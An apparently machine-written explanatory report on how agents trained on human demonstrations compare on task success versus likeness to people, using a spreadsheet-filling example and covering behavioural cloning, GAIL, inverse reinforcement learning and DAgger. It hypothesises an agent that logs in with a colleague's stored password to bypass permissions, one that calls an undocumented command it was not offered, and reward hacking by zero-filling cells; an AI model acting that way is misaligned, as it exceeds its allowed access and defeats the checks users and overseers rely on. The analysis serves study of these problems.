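# Should an AI agent act like a person or just complete the task? Task success and behavioural fidelity in agents trained on human demonstrations

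## The question and the terms it needs

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer on someone's behalf. It receives an instruction in ordinary language, observes the screen, and clicks, types or runs commands until it ends the task. Developers train many of these agents partly on recordings of people doing similar work, so an agent can be judged on whether it completed the task or on whether it worked as a person would. The two judgements often agree. The hard cases are those in which an agent copies people closely but fails, or succeeds by a route that nobody sitting at the screen could have taken.

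### One spreadsheet, four ways to fill it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, quotes an example in its review of OSWorld, a standard set of test tasks for agents that use ordinary desktop software. A spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free counterpart of Microsoft Excel, and the instruction is to fill every blank cell in B1:E30 with the value directly above it. For example, someone who asked *How do I "Fill Down" in Libreoffice Calc?* on the LibreOffice help forum had a column reading A, B, blank, blank, C, blank, blank, blank, and wanted A, B, B, B, C, C, C, C.

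An agent could work through the spreadsheet by clicking and typing. A person would just copy and paste to fill three or four gaps, but for dozens there is a trick obscure enough that people go to the forum for it. A reply in the thread *Does Calc has such special option as there is in Excel* explains the steps. In some empty columns beside the data, the user enters a formula that refers to the cell directly above and extends it downwards. The user then copies the original columns on top of the formulas, using Paste Special with the option to skip empty cells. The original values overwrite the formulas, but where the original cell was empty, the formula remains and displays the value from the row above. Finally, the user copies the results back over B1:E30 as plain values.

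A Python script could edit the file instead, filling each blank cell with the nearest value above it in the same column and then saving. Epoch AI says this is "not how a human would do this task", though it earns the same score on OSWorld.

Applications also contain commands that their developers wrote for internal use and never documented publicly. Suppose the agent finds and calls one in the spreadsheet program that fills blanks directly. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) offered agents 158 ready-made tools for the OSWorld tasks, including "fill_blank_down", which copies values into the blank cells of whole columns in a single call. The imagined command would have the same effect, but the agent was not offered it as a tool.

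Finally, suppose the agent's account lacks permission to change the file. The agent finds a colleague's saved password, logs in as that colleague, and makes the edit with ordinary clicks and keystrokes.

All four ways can leave the same values in the same cells, so comparing the finished spreadsheet with the correct one would not show which was used, though an access log might.

### Agents, policies and two ways to train them

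The vocabulary for such cases comes from machine learning, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual definitions. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment changes in response. The set of actions the agent is technically able to take is its action space. A policy is the rule by which it picks among them, nowadays usually a neural network. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the full sequence from one attempt:

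$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$$

In the spreadsheet case, a state might be a screenshot of the half-filled columns, and an action might be a click on cell D2. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an openly published system for building computer-use agents, lists twelve kinds of human action that its agents can reproduce, including clicks, drags, scrolling, typed text, key combinations and waiting. An agent whose action space consists of human actions can still do a task differently from a person, for example by typing a script into a terminal window.

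Most of these actions go through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus made for people. An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that lets one program operate another without the screen. Jia and colleagues note that installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps through the GUI but only one call through a tool. API calls are also easier to check. According to Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, an API call names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can verify the caller, test the request against its rules and keep a record. The meaning of a click depends on what was under the cursor at that moment.

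A demonstration is a step-by-step recording of what appeared on the screen and what a person did while doing a task. In *UI-Mate* (2026), it consists of every mouse and keyboard action in a successful run, with a screenshot before and after each. Santana also allows the demonstrator to be a scripted controller, and *UI-Mate* also accepts runs by a stronger agent. Because this report concerns likeness to people, the demonstrator is a person unless the text says otherwise.

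Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. If the recordings contain $M$ pairs of state and action, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

If the person in the recording opens Paste Special and the policy gives that action a probability of 0.5, the step adds about 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11. So the policy improves, by this measure, as it gives higher probability to what the person did. The formula does not include whether the blank cells were filled, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low error on recordings kept back for testing "does not guarantee task success".

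Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to obtain a higher reward. The quantity to increase is the average reward $R$ over the policy's own attempts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

*OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines a reward of this kind. The agent receives it at the final step: 1 if the end state meets the objective, a fraction for partial success, and otherwise 0. An agent also earns the reward by correctly reporting that a task is impossible. This formula does not include the demonstrator. A developer can add terms for how the agent proceeds, but if the reward depends only on the end state, an agent that uses the script or the borrowed password earns the same reward as one that honestly clicks through the task.

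### Task success, and three kinds of likeness

Task success means that the environment reached the required end state, whatever steps the agent took. Somebody has to write a test for that end state, and the test may be weaker than the instruction. If the test only checked for blanks in B1:E30, an agent could pass by putting a zero in each blank cell. Meeting the measured requirement of a task while missing its intent is called reward hacking. The four ways raise a different problem, because each of them carries out the instruction.

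Behavioural fidelity is how closely the agent's conduct matches that of the people it learned from. Researchers who build simulated users currently use the term. *COGENT* (2026) measures "behavioral fidelity" against people's choices and sequences of interaction. For the sequences, it sorts physical actions into eight classes and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an agent's sequence into a person's, adjusted for length. It then compares the result with the differences among people doing the same task, so a score of one means the agent differs from people as much as they differ from each other on average. Any measure of fidelity needs a baseline like this, because people fill a column in different ways.

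*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that researchers differ from task to task on how closely an agent must match a demonstration. The exact trajectory matters for some tasks, while for others a similar result by another path is acceptable.

The answer also depends on the level of detail at which behaviour is compared. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels recordings at four levels: the raw operation (a click), its function in the interface (selecting a button), the method it belongs to (editing a paragraph) and the goal. It then scores how far two sets of recordings share recurring patterns. For operations, an agent using mouse and keyboard scored 42.8 against sighted people, who scored 86.2 against one another. For methods, the scores were 73.5 and 76.8,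 so the agent was almost as similar to sighted people as they were to one another. It also matters which people the agent is compared with. Navigation made up 70.8% of the actions of blind participants, who used a keyboard and screen reader, and 39.7% of those of sighted participants, although both groups mostly used the same methods.

"Fidelity" is therefore too broad a term to use in the argument, so this reference splits it into manner, route and restraint. The split was made for this reference and is not an established taxonomy. It overlaps with the four levels just described, but none of those levels concerns permission, which is the central issue in the case of the borrowed password.

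Manner is the fine detail of behaviour, such as timing, cursor movement and typing rhythm. An agent can click the same cells as a person while its cursor jumps straight to each target and its text appears all at once. Whether an agent could learn human manner depends first on what the recordings capture. *OpenCUA* (Wang and colleagues) stores only the start and end of each mouse movement. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cursor's whole path, along with video at 30 frames per second.

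An agent's route is the steps it takes, their order and the interface it uses. A shortcut is a route to the result that skips steps the demonstrators took, and it may be permitted or forbidden. An agent's route can also match a person's only in part. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 recordings of hired professionals with 64 agent runs on the same 16 work tasks. At a coarse level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. But the agents used programs 93.8% of the time, including for slides and logos, where people mostly worked on the screen. At a finer level, the agents' steps matched those of people who also used programs 34.9% of the time, and those of people who did not 7.1% of the time. An agent that writes scripts therefore resembles the professionals who do so fairly well. The undocumented command has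 no such human counterpart, at least among people who use the application but did not build it.

Restraint concerns which limits the agent respects during a task: permissions, instructions and other people's accounts. Zhu and Cai discuss a related matter, delegated authority, which covers what changes a system may make and whose authorisation it needs. They point out that a technically successful call can still violate an institution's policy or a preference the user never stated. Plenty of people borrow passwords, so an agent can resemble people in general and still lack restraint. The test is whether it keeps to the limits its demonstrators kept to. Recordings may show little of this, because a person who leaves a colleague's account alone performs no action to record.

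Set against these three, the four ways of filling the spreadsheet look quite different from one another:

| Way of filling the blanks | Manner | Route | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking and typing | Human or not, depending on timing and movement | Human | Kept |
| Python script | Little to compare | Unlike most people, like some programmers | Kept, if the user allows the agent to run code |
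| Undocumented command | Nothing to compare | Closed to an ordinary user | Unclear: nobody forbade it and nobody offered it |
| Someone else's login | Can be fully human | Human, apart from the login | Broken |

The borrowed login is the only clear breach among the unusual cases, yet it can look the most human. The script hardly resembles a person at work, but it may be harmless. Asking an agent to "act like a person" therefore involves three demands, and an agent can meet one while failing another.

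### The main positions

People who build and study agents can take four broad positions. The first is to copy people, so that the agent does what competent demonstrators did and is judged by how closely it matches them. The second is to optimise the result and let the agent find whatever steps produce it. The third, more cautious, is to optimise the result within limits that people set, such as a list of permitted tools and accounts. The fourth is to have the agent do what an overseer would approve, including steps that no demonstrator took.

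These approaches give different answers in the spreadsheet example. Copying people favours the formula trick or patient retyping, and it excludes the borrowed password only if the demonstrators never borrowed one. Optimising the result gives no reason to prefer any of the four ways unless one works more reliably. Limits set in advance can exclude the password and allow the script, but they may well not cover the undocumented command if the person who wrote them had never heard of it. An overseer who understood what that command did could rule on it when it came up.

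## What demonstrations do and do not tell an agent

Suppose a company records twenty employees filling the blanks in B1:E30. All twenty use the formula trick, each works in their own account, and nobody opens a second file. An agent can learn from these recordings by copying what people did at each screen, by reproducing how often they were in each situation and what they did there, or by working out what they wanted and pursuing it. On a spreadsheet just like the recorded ones, all three methods may well produce the same behaviour. They can produce different behaviour when the agent meets an unfamiliar screen or has abilities the employees lacked.

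### Copying the action in each state

Behavioural cloning lowers the loss $L(\theta)$, the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions. Let $\pi_E$ stand for the policy the demonstrators followed. With enough recordings, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_E}\left[H\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

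The entropy $H$ measures how much people's choices vary in a given state, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's probabilities depart from people's, and is zero only when the two agree. Training therefore pushes the agent towards people's mixture of actions. If twelve of the twenty employees opened Paste Special at some screen and eight began retyping, the lowest possible average loss there would be 0.67, which an agent would reach by opening Paste Special 60% of the time and retyping 40% of the time. An agent that opened Paste Special 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.85, even if the people who retyped made more mistakes.

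This kind of training is common well beyond agents. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) called imitation a dominant paradigm in machine learning, since object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. For an agent that acts over many steps, though, the loss covers only the states that people visited, so it does not directly constrain what the agent does at a dialogue box that none of the twenty employees saw.

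### Matching how often things happen

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng wanted a method that would work on a highway, where the traffic differs each time and a copied trajectory is useless. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the designer list features of the state, written $\phi(s)$, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. A policy's feature expectations are the totals it accumulates on average:

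$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver is trying to maximise some weighted sum of the features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's expected total reward is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, and it follows that

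$$\left| w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \right| \le \left\| \mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E) \right\|_2$$

So if the agent's feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the driver's, its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the driver's whatever the driver's weights were, and the algorithm doesn't need to identify those weights. It finds weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is small.

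One of the two researchers then drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the priority was to avoid collisions, and in the "nasty" style it was to hit as many cars as possible. The agent learned both styles, avoiding collisions or causing them as the driver had. Its average on the collision feature was 0.0001 after the nice demonstration, compared with 0 for the driver, and 0.133 after the nasty one, compared with 0.117 for the driver.

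A list of features leaves out whatever the designer did not think of. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the list and compared complete patterns of states and actions. They used the occupancy measure, which is roughly how often a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

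Their method, known as GAIL, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the agent's pairs of state and action from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. Together they approach this objective:

$$\min_\pi \; D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_E}) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and the second term rewards some randomness in the policy. Researchers still use this formulation. For example, *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it in work on imitation among several agents.

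Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control problems. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how well GAIL handles the variety in human recordings. On the hardest problem, making a humanoid walk, cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried. Cloning did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task when there were few demonstrations. In the ideal case the two methods produce the same policy, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. But cloning compares actions only in the states that the demonstrator reached, while GAIL also takes in the states that the agent reaches by itself, so GAIL is less exposed to small errors that compound.

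Matching recorded frequencies has its own problem, which affects whether an agent learns restraint. Ho and Ermon point out that an agent required to match them exactly could never enter a state or take an action that the recordings lack, "simply due to lack of data". None of the twenty employees logged in as a colleague, and none met a merged cell in column D. Both have a recorded frequency of zero, although the login is probably missing because people would have thought it wrong and the merged cell because it never came up. GAIL relaxes the exact match and lets the networks generalise from nearby cases, but nothing in its objective distinguishes a forbidden action from one that merely went unrecorded.

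### Inferring the goal

A person who watched the recordings would say that the employees wanted the blanks filled. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to make that step formally, by searching for a reward $R$ under which no other policy does better than the demonstrator's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

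Many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because every policy is then equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the problem, therefore first characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and then considers how to choose among them.

In the spreadsheet case the ambiguity is easy to write down. Take three candidate goals, each worth 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 otherwise. All twenty recordings earn 1 on every goal, but the four ways of filling the blanks do not:

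| Way of filling the blanks | Reach this file state | Reach it through the menus | Reach it without touching other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking and typing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Python script | 1 | 0 | 1, if the script itself leaves no file behind |
| Undocumented command | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone else's login | 1 | 1 | 0, because the agent opens a stored password |

Another thousand recordings of the same kind would not show which restrictions the agent should follow. Recordings of different situations would help, such as someone working when the menus are out of order, or someone who could save ten minutes by opening a colleague's file but does not. The agent also cannot adopt every restriction that fits the recordings, since they may also fit "reach the goal on a weekday" and "reach the goal on a screen 1,920 pixels wide".

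Ho and Ermon proved a general version of this point. They used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning which, restated for rewards instead of costs, looks for the $R$ that gives the demonstrator the greatest advantage over the best rival policy:

$$\max_{R}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + H(\pi)\Big)\right]$$

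As in GAIL, the term $H(\pi)$ favours some randomness. If $R$ can be any function of state and action, with no penalty for complexity, then an agent trained on the result has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Unrestricted goal inference therefore amounts to copying, because "click this button on this screen" is an admissible goal. The agent generalises beyond the recorded route only because someone restricted the goals it could infer, for instance to those that depend only on the file's contents. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not classify GAIL fully as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL skips the search for a goal.

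The driving experiment gives a small example of the trouble that restricted goals can still cause. In one style, the driver kept to the verge and came back onto the road to ram cars. In another, the driver stayed in the middle lane, ignored other cars and so crashed into them. The collision feature averaged 0.0600 in both. The algorithm separated the two styles mainly by lane, but the weights behind its chosen policies rewarded collisions in both cases, with a weight of 0.108 for the driver who rammed cars and 0.009 for the one who ignored them. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. This did not harm the imitation on the simulated highway, but on a different road, an agent with a slight reward for collisions might not drive like somebody who is indifferent to them.

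Inferring goals from demonstrations also requires assumptions about how people pursue goals, and the usual assumptions are crude. Muni, Derman and colleagues note in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that standard methods assume people maximise their average return and choose based on the current state alone. Behavioural economists have found that people are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience. For example, an employee who once ruined a spreadsheet with a bad formula may retype values by hand for years afterwards. A method built on the standard assumptions could mistake the typing for part of the employee's goal.

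Some methods infer only the next step towards a person's goal. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes agents that predict the state an expert would soon reach, then choose an action that leads there. Trained on fifteen recordings of people playing a video game, such an agent completed its task 85% of the time, compared with about 60% for behaviour cloning. The gain comes from resolving ambiguity about what the person was doing. Because the agent still aims for the state a person would have reached next, it has little reason to look for a script that would complete the task another way.

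### The same action with a different body

Every comparison so far assumes that one can tell when the agent and the person did the same thing. In robotics and animal behaviour, the difficulty of establishing this is called the correspondence problem. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, argue that to judge that one agent copied another, one must assume a mapping between the two. For two animals of the same species, the mapping is obvious, such as left arm to left arm and tail to tail. It is not obvious when the person uses a mouse and the agent calls an API.

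*Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) describes imitation in general terms. The demonstrator passes through a sequence of subgoals, and the imitator, whose body may be different, must find its own actions that lead through corresponding subgoals. These can correspond in states, actions, effects or some combination, so somebody has to choose which to compare. In the paper's test environment, a queen wanders over a chessboard and a piece of another type tries to follow. A bishop can copy the queen's diagonal moves exactly but can never reach a square of the other colour, while a knight can reach any square but never by a queen's move. Whether the bishop or the knight imitates the queen better depends on whether one compares moves or squares.

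Their other example is a robot that learns to paint walls by watching a human painter. It can repeat the painter's brush strokes in order, or throw a bucket of paint at the wall and aim for the same even coverage. They suggest checking whether the paint covers the whole wall and whether any has landed on the windows or carpet. The second check measures restraint, which an inspection of the wall alone would miss.

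A similar choice arises at a coarser level of detail. Alissandrakis and colleagues cite Byrne and Russon's distinction between copying the surface form of a behaviour and copying its organisation. A Python script could follow the plan of the formula trick without any clicks, and it would then match the employees' route in organisation but not in surface form.

Developers of computer-use agents often avoid the problem by giving the agent the same actions a person uses, as OpenCUA does with its list of clicks, drags and keystrokes. Where that is impossible, they can leave actions out of the comparison. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) adapts GAIL to match transitions from one state to the next, so the agent only has to change the world in the way the demonstrator did. Developers must still decide what the state includes. If it is the contents of the cells, an agent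 that fills them one at a time through an API matches a person who retypes them one at a time, but a script that saves all the values at once does not, because no demonstrator changed them all in a single step. If the state is a screenshot, neither the API agent nor the script matches, because the person's screenshots show menus and dialogue boxes that theirs lack.

### Abilities that only one side has

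In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano gives an example in which no good correspondence exists between a person and the robot they are training to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. Let $q$ be the share of the robot's attempts that end in a collapse. A randomly chosen attempt by the robot then resembles a randomly chosen attempt by the person with probability $0.05q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Cloning also favours failure. The desired behaviour, slow but successful stacking, never appears in the recordings, so the robot can reduce only the $-0.05 \log q$ part of the loss, which is smallest when it always fails.

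*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which a classifier is trained to distinguish the human player from the agent. The human sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot learn to do. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human, and training then rewards the agent for trying to collect stars. The agent can end up with very few points even if it was capable of matching the human's score. The star becomes the target only because collecting it is the easiest way to tell the two players apart.

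Christiano's remedy, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to adapt as well. The agent tries to look like the human, and the human tries to look like the agent while still always completing the task. In the game, the player sees which behaviour the classifier is using to tell them apart, stops collecting stars and scores points in other ways. The classifier then has to find a new difference, and the process repeats. An employee making recordings could similarly type the cell range instead of dragging across it if the agent handled drags badly. Christiano suspects that researchers already do this informally when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can manage.

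The procedure teaches the agent whatever lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and the human's. More exactly, it fails at a task if the classifier can divide the methods of doing it into two groups, one with no method the human can use successfully and one with no method the agent can use successfully. The intersection can be so small that, if the human can only walk and the agent can only crawl, it does not include moving at all. The human also has to work to understand the classifier well enough to know what to avoid. The advantage is that no part of the system searches for actions based on their effects on the world. The human alone decides how to achieve the task, and Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

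Conversely, computer-use agents can often do things the human cannot. An agent may be able to read a whole file at once or call an undocumented command. A discriminator trained on the twenty recordings would soon learn to identify the agent by such actions and would penalise them all, whether harmless or harmful. Restricting the agent to behaviour that both it and the employee can produce does not help, because the employee cannot imitate an internal command. Inferring the goal allows the agent to use these abilities, provided the inferred goal concerns the file and not the menus, but it then also allows the agent to use the borrowed password.

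Christiano accepts that an agent that directly imitates an expert cannot outperform the expert. He proposes improving the demonstrator. If people use AI tools while recording demonstrations, the agent learns to imitate a person working with those tools. For example, if an employee has an assistant write and run a Python script, using the script becomes a demonstrated way to do the task. Each such recording adds to the actions the agent is permitted to take, and a person has at least seen each one. This does not cover methods the agent finds by itself, for which Christiano's other proposals rely on an overseer's approval.

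### When copying the route is sensible

Psychologists have studied the same choice in children and apes. They call it imitation when a learner copies the demonstrator's actions, and emulation when it reproduces the result in its own way. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested what makes a learner prefer one or the other, using two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. A reward lay in a tube that could be reached only through a door at the front. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier and had no effect, then opened the door and used the stick to pull out the reward. With the transparent box, the learner could see that the steps on top were useless.

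Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched three demonstrations before their first attempt and one more before each later attempt. Horner and Whiten counted what share of stick insertions went into the useless hole:

| Learners | Box order | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Opaque, then transparent | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | Transparent, then opaque | 0% | 8% |
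| Children | Opaque, then transparent | 71% | 80% |
| Children | Transparent, then opaque | 75% | 80% |

These are medians for groups of six chimpanzees or eight children, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the contrast is large. The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did and left it out when they could. Those who began with the transparent box kept ignoring the step when the box was opaque. The three- and four-year-old children copied it with either box, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) used another procedure and similarly found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while children often reproduced actions.

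The chimpanzees' policy is reasonable for a software agent, as long as the agent judges correctly whether it faces a clear or an opaque box. Moving the cursor to a menu plainly contributes nothing to the values in a file, but other steps only look useless. The last step of the formula trick pastes the results as plain values. An agent that learned from screenshots might drop this conversion as redundant, because pasting the formulas would show the same numbers on the screen. The numbers would go wrong later, when somebody sorted the rows and each formula referred to a different neighbouring cell. For an agent that sees only the screen, the spreadsheet is partly an opaque box, and copying the employees is safer where the agent can't see what a step does.

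A learner can also consider what else the demonstrator could have done. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her using both hands to hold a blanket around herself, as if cold. A week later, 69% of the infants in the first group used their own heads, compared with 21% in the second. The researchers concluded that infants copy an odd method when the adult seems to have chosen it for a reason, and ignore it when circumstances explain it. Gergely argues that infants take a "teleological stance", in which they relate actions, goals and constraints by assuming that people act rationally. Inverse reinforcement learning rests on much the same assumption.

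Researchers dispute whether infants really reason this way. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, replicated the original pattern, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. But when the adult wore the blanket through a five-minute warm-up, so that infants got used to the sight, 73% copied her even though her hands were still occupied. They argue that the blanket had merely distracted the infants in the original experiment. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also reports no evidence of rational inference. Another group argues that infants copy more when the adult's hands rest on the table because they must rest their own hands there to lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model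 of infant imitation*, reply that those results have other explanations.

The experiment by Beisert and colleagues is strong evidence against the rational reading for infants of that age. The reasoning is sound whether or not infants use it, and it applies closely to demonstrations on a computer. An employee who fills the blanks through the menus usually has no API available and cannot write Python. Like the woman in the blanket, the employee used the only means available, so the recording is weak evidence of whether the menus matter. If the employee is a programmer who writes scripts all day but still uses the menus for this one file, there is probably a reason, and an agent should hesitate before taking another route. Recordings seldom include what the demonstrator was able to do, so a developer who wants the agent to draw this distinction has to supply that information separately.

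The children's copying may also mean that a step can matter without having any effect in the box. In a pilot study for Horner and Whiten's experiment, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. Psychologists call this a ritual stance, in which people copy a procedure because that is how it is done, and contrast it with an instrumental stance, in which they copy to get the result. In *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, a commentary from the AI company DeepMind, Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that both kinds of copying can emerge from ordinary trial-and-error learning in the right environments, without explicit deliberation. If they are right, an agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn to follow the human route, so long as its environment rewarded conformity as well as results. Many steps in office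 work are like this. Noting each change in a shared log, or asking the file's owner before editing it, doesn't change the values in B1:E30, so an agent that had learned to discard every step without a visible effect on the cells would discard those too.

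## Why copying people and finishing tasks come apart in training

Suppose the company trains two agents to fill the blanks in B1:E30. One learns to predict what the twenty employees did on each recorded screen. It can match their actions on almost every screen and still leave the spreadsheet half finished. The other agent gets a reward whenever the cells end up with the right values, and it can fill them reliably using steps that no employee took.

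### Small errors over a long task

Say the formula trick takes 50 clicks and keystrokes, and the cloned agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, its errors are independent, and any error fails the task, it will finish about 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To finish 95% of 50-step tasks, it would have to be right 99.9% of the time at each step. So an agent can look very human when judged one step at a time and still fail about two in five 50-step tasks.

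Accuracy may also drop after the first mistake. An agent that opens the wrong dialogue box faces a screen that may appear in none of the recordings, so it is more likely to go wrong again. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let each of $T$ steps carry a cost between 0 and 1, let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the agent's action differs from the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator visits. Then

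$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because the agent can first go wrong at any of $T$ steps, and one mistake can affect up to $T$ steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. With an error rate of 1% per step, an average of 10.9 steps would then be wrong in a 50-step task and 37.2 in a 100-step task, so doubling the task's length more than triples the number of wrong steps. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

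More recordings do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller on a person's steering in a racing game whose track floats in space, and the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps they added. The laps were nearly all alike, so they contained little about how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., a player trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from some distance away, so no example covered what to do when pressed up against a wall. Similarly, if an employee never opens the wrong dialogue box while being recorded, the agent has no example of how to close it.

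Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a policy on the recordings and lets it attempt the task. The expert then states what they would have done in each state the policy reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. The corresponding bound is

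$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

$\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error any available policy achieves on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the agent mistypes a value and can undo it, $u$ is small, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. If the agent saves over the only copy of a file, $u$ may be as large as the task's length, and the cost again grows quadratically.

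DAgger still trains the agent to copy people, but also trains it on what a person would do after the agent's own mistakes. For this, an employee has to look through the agent's half-finished spreadsheets and say what to do on each screen, which is slower and duller than being recorded at work.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic growth as a basic weakness of behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it disappears under four conditions:

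- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the loss $L(\theta)$ used for cloning throughout this report.
- The demonstrator's policy is among those the network could represent.
- The total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and some fixed $R$, however many steps the attempt takes.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step.

Suppose also that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. With $n$ recordings and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

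$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is again the average reward. The number of steps does not appear. For a task worth 1 when complete, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500.

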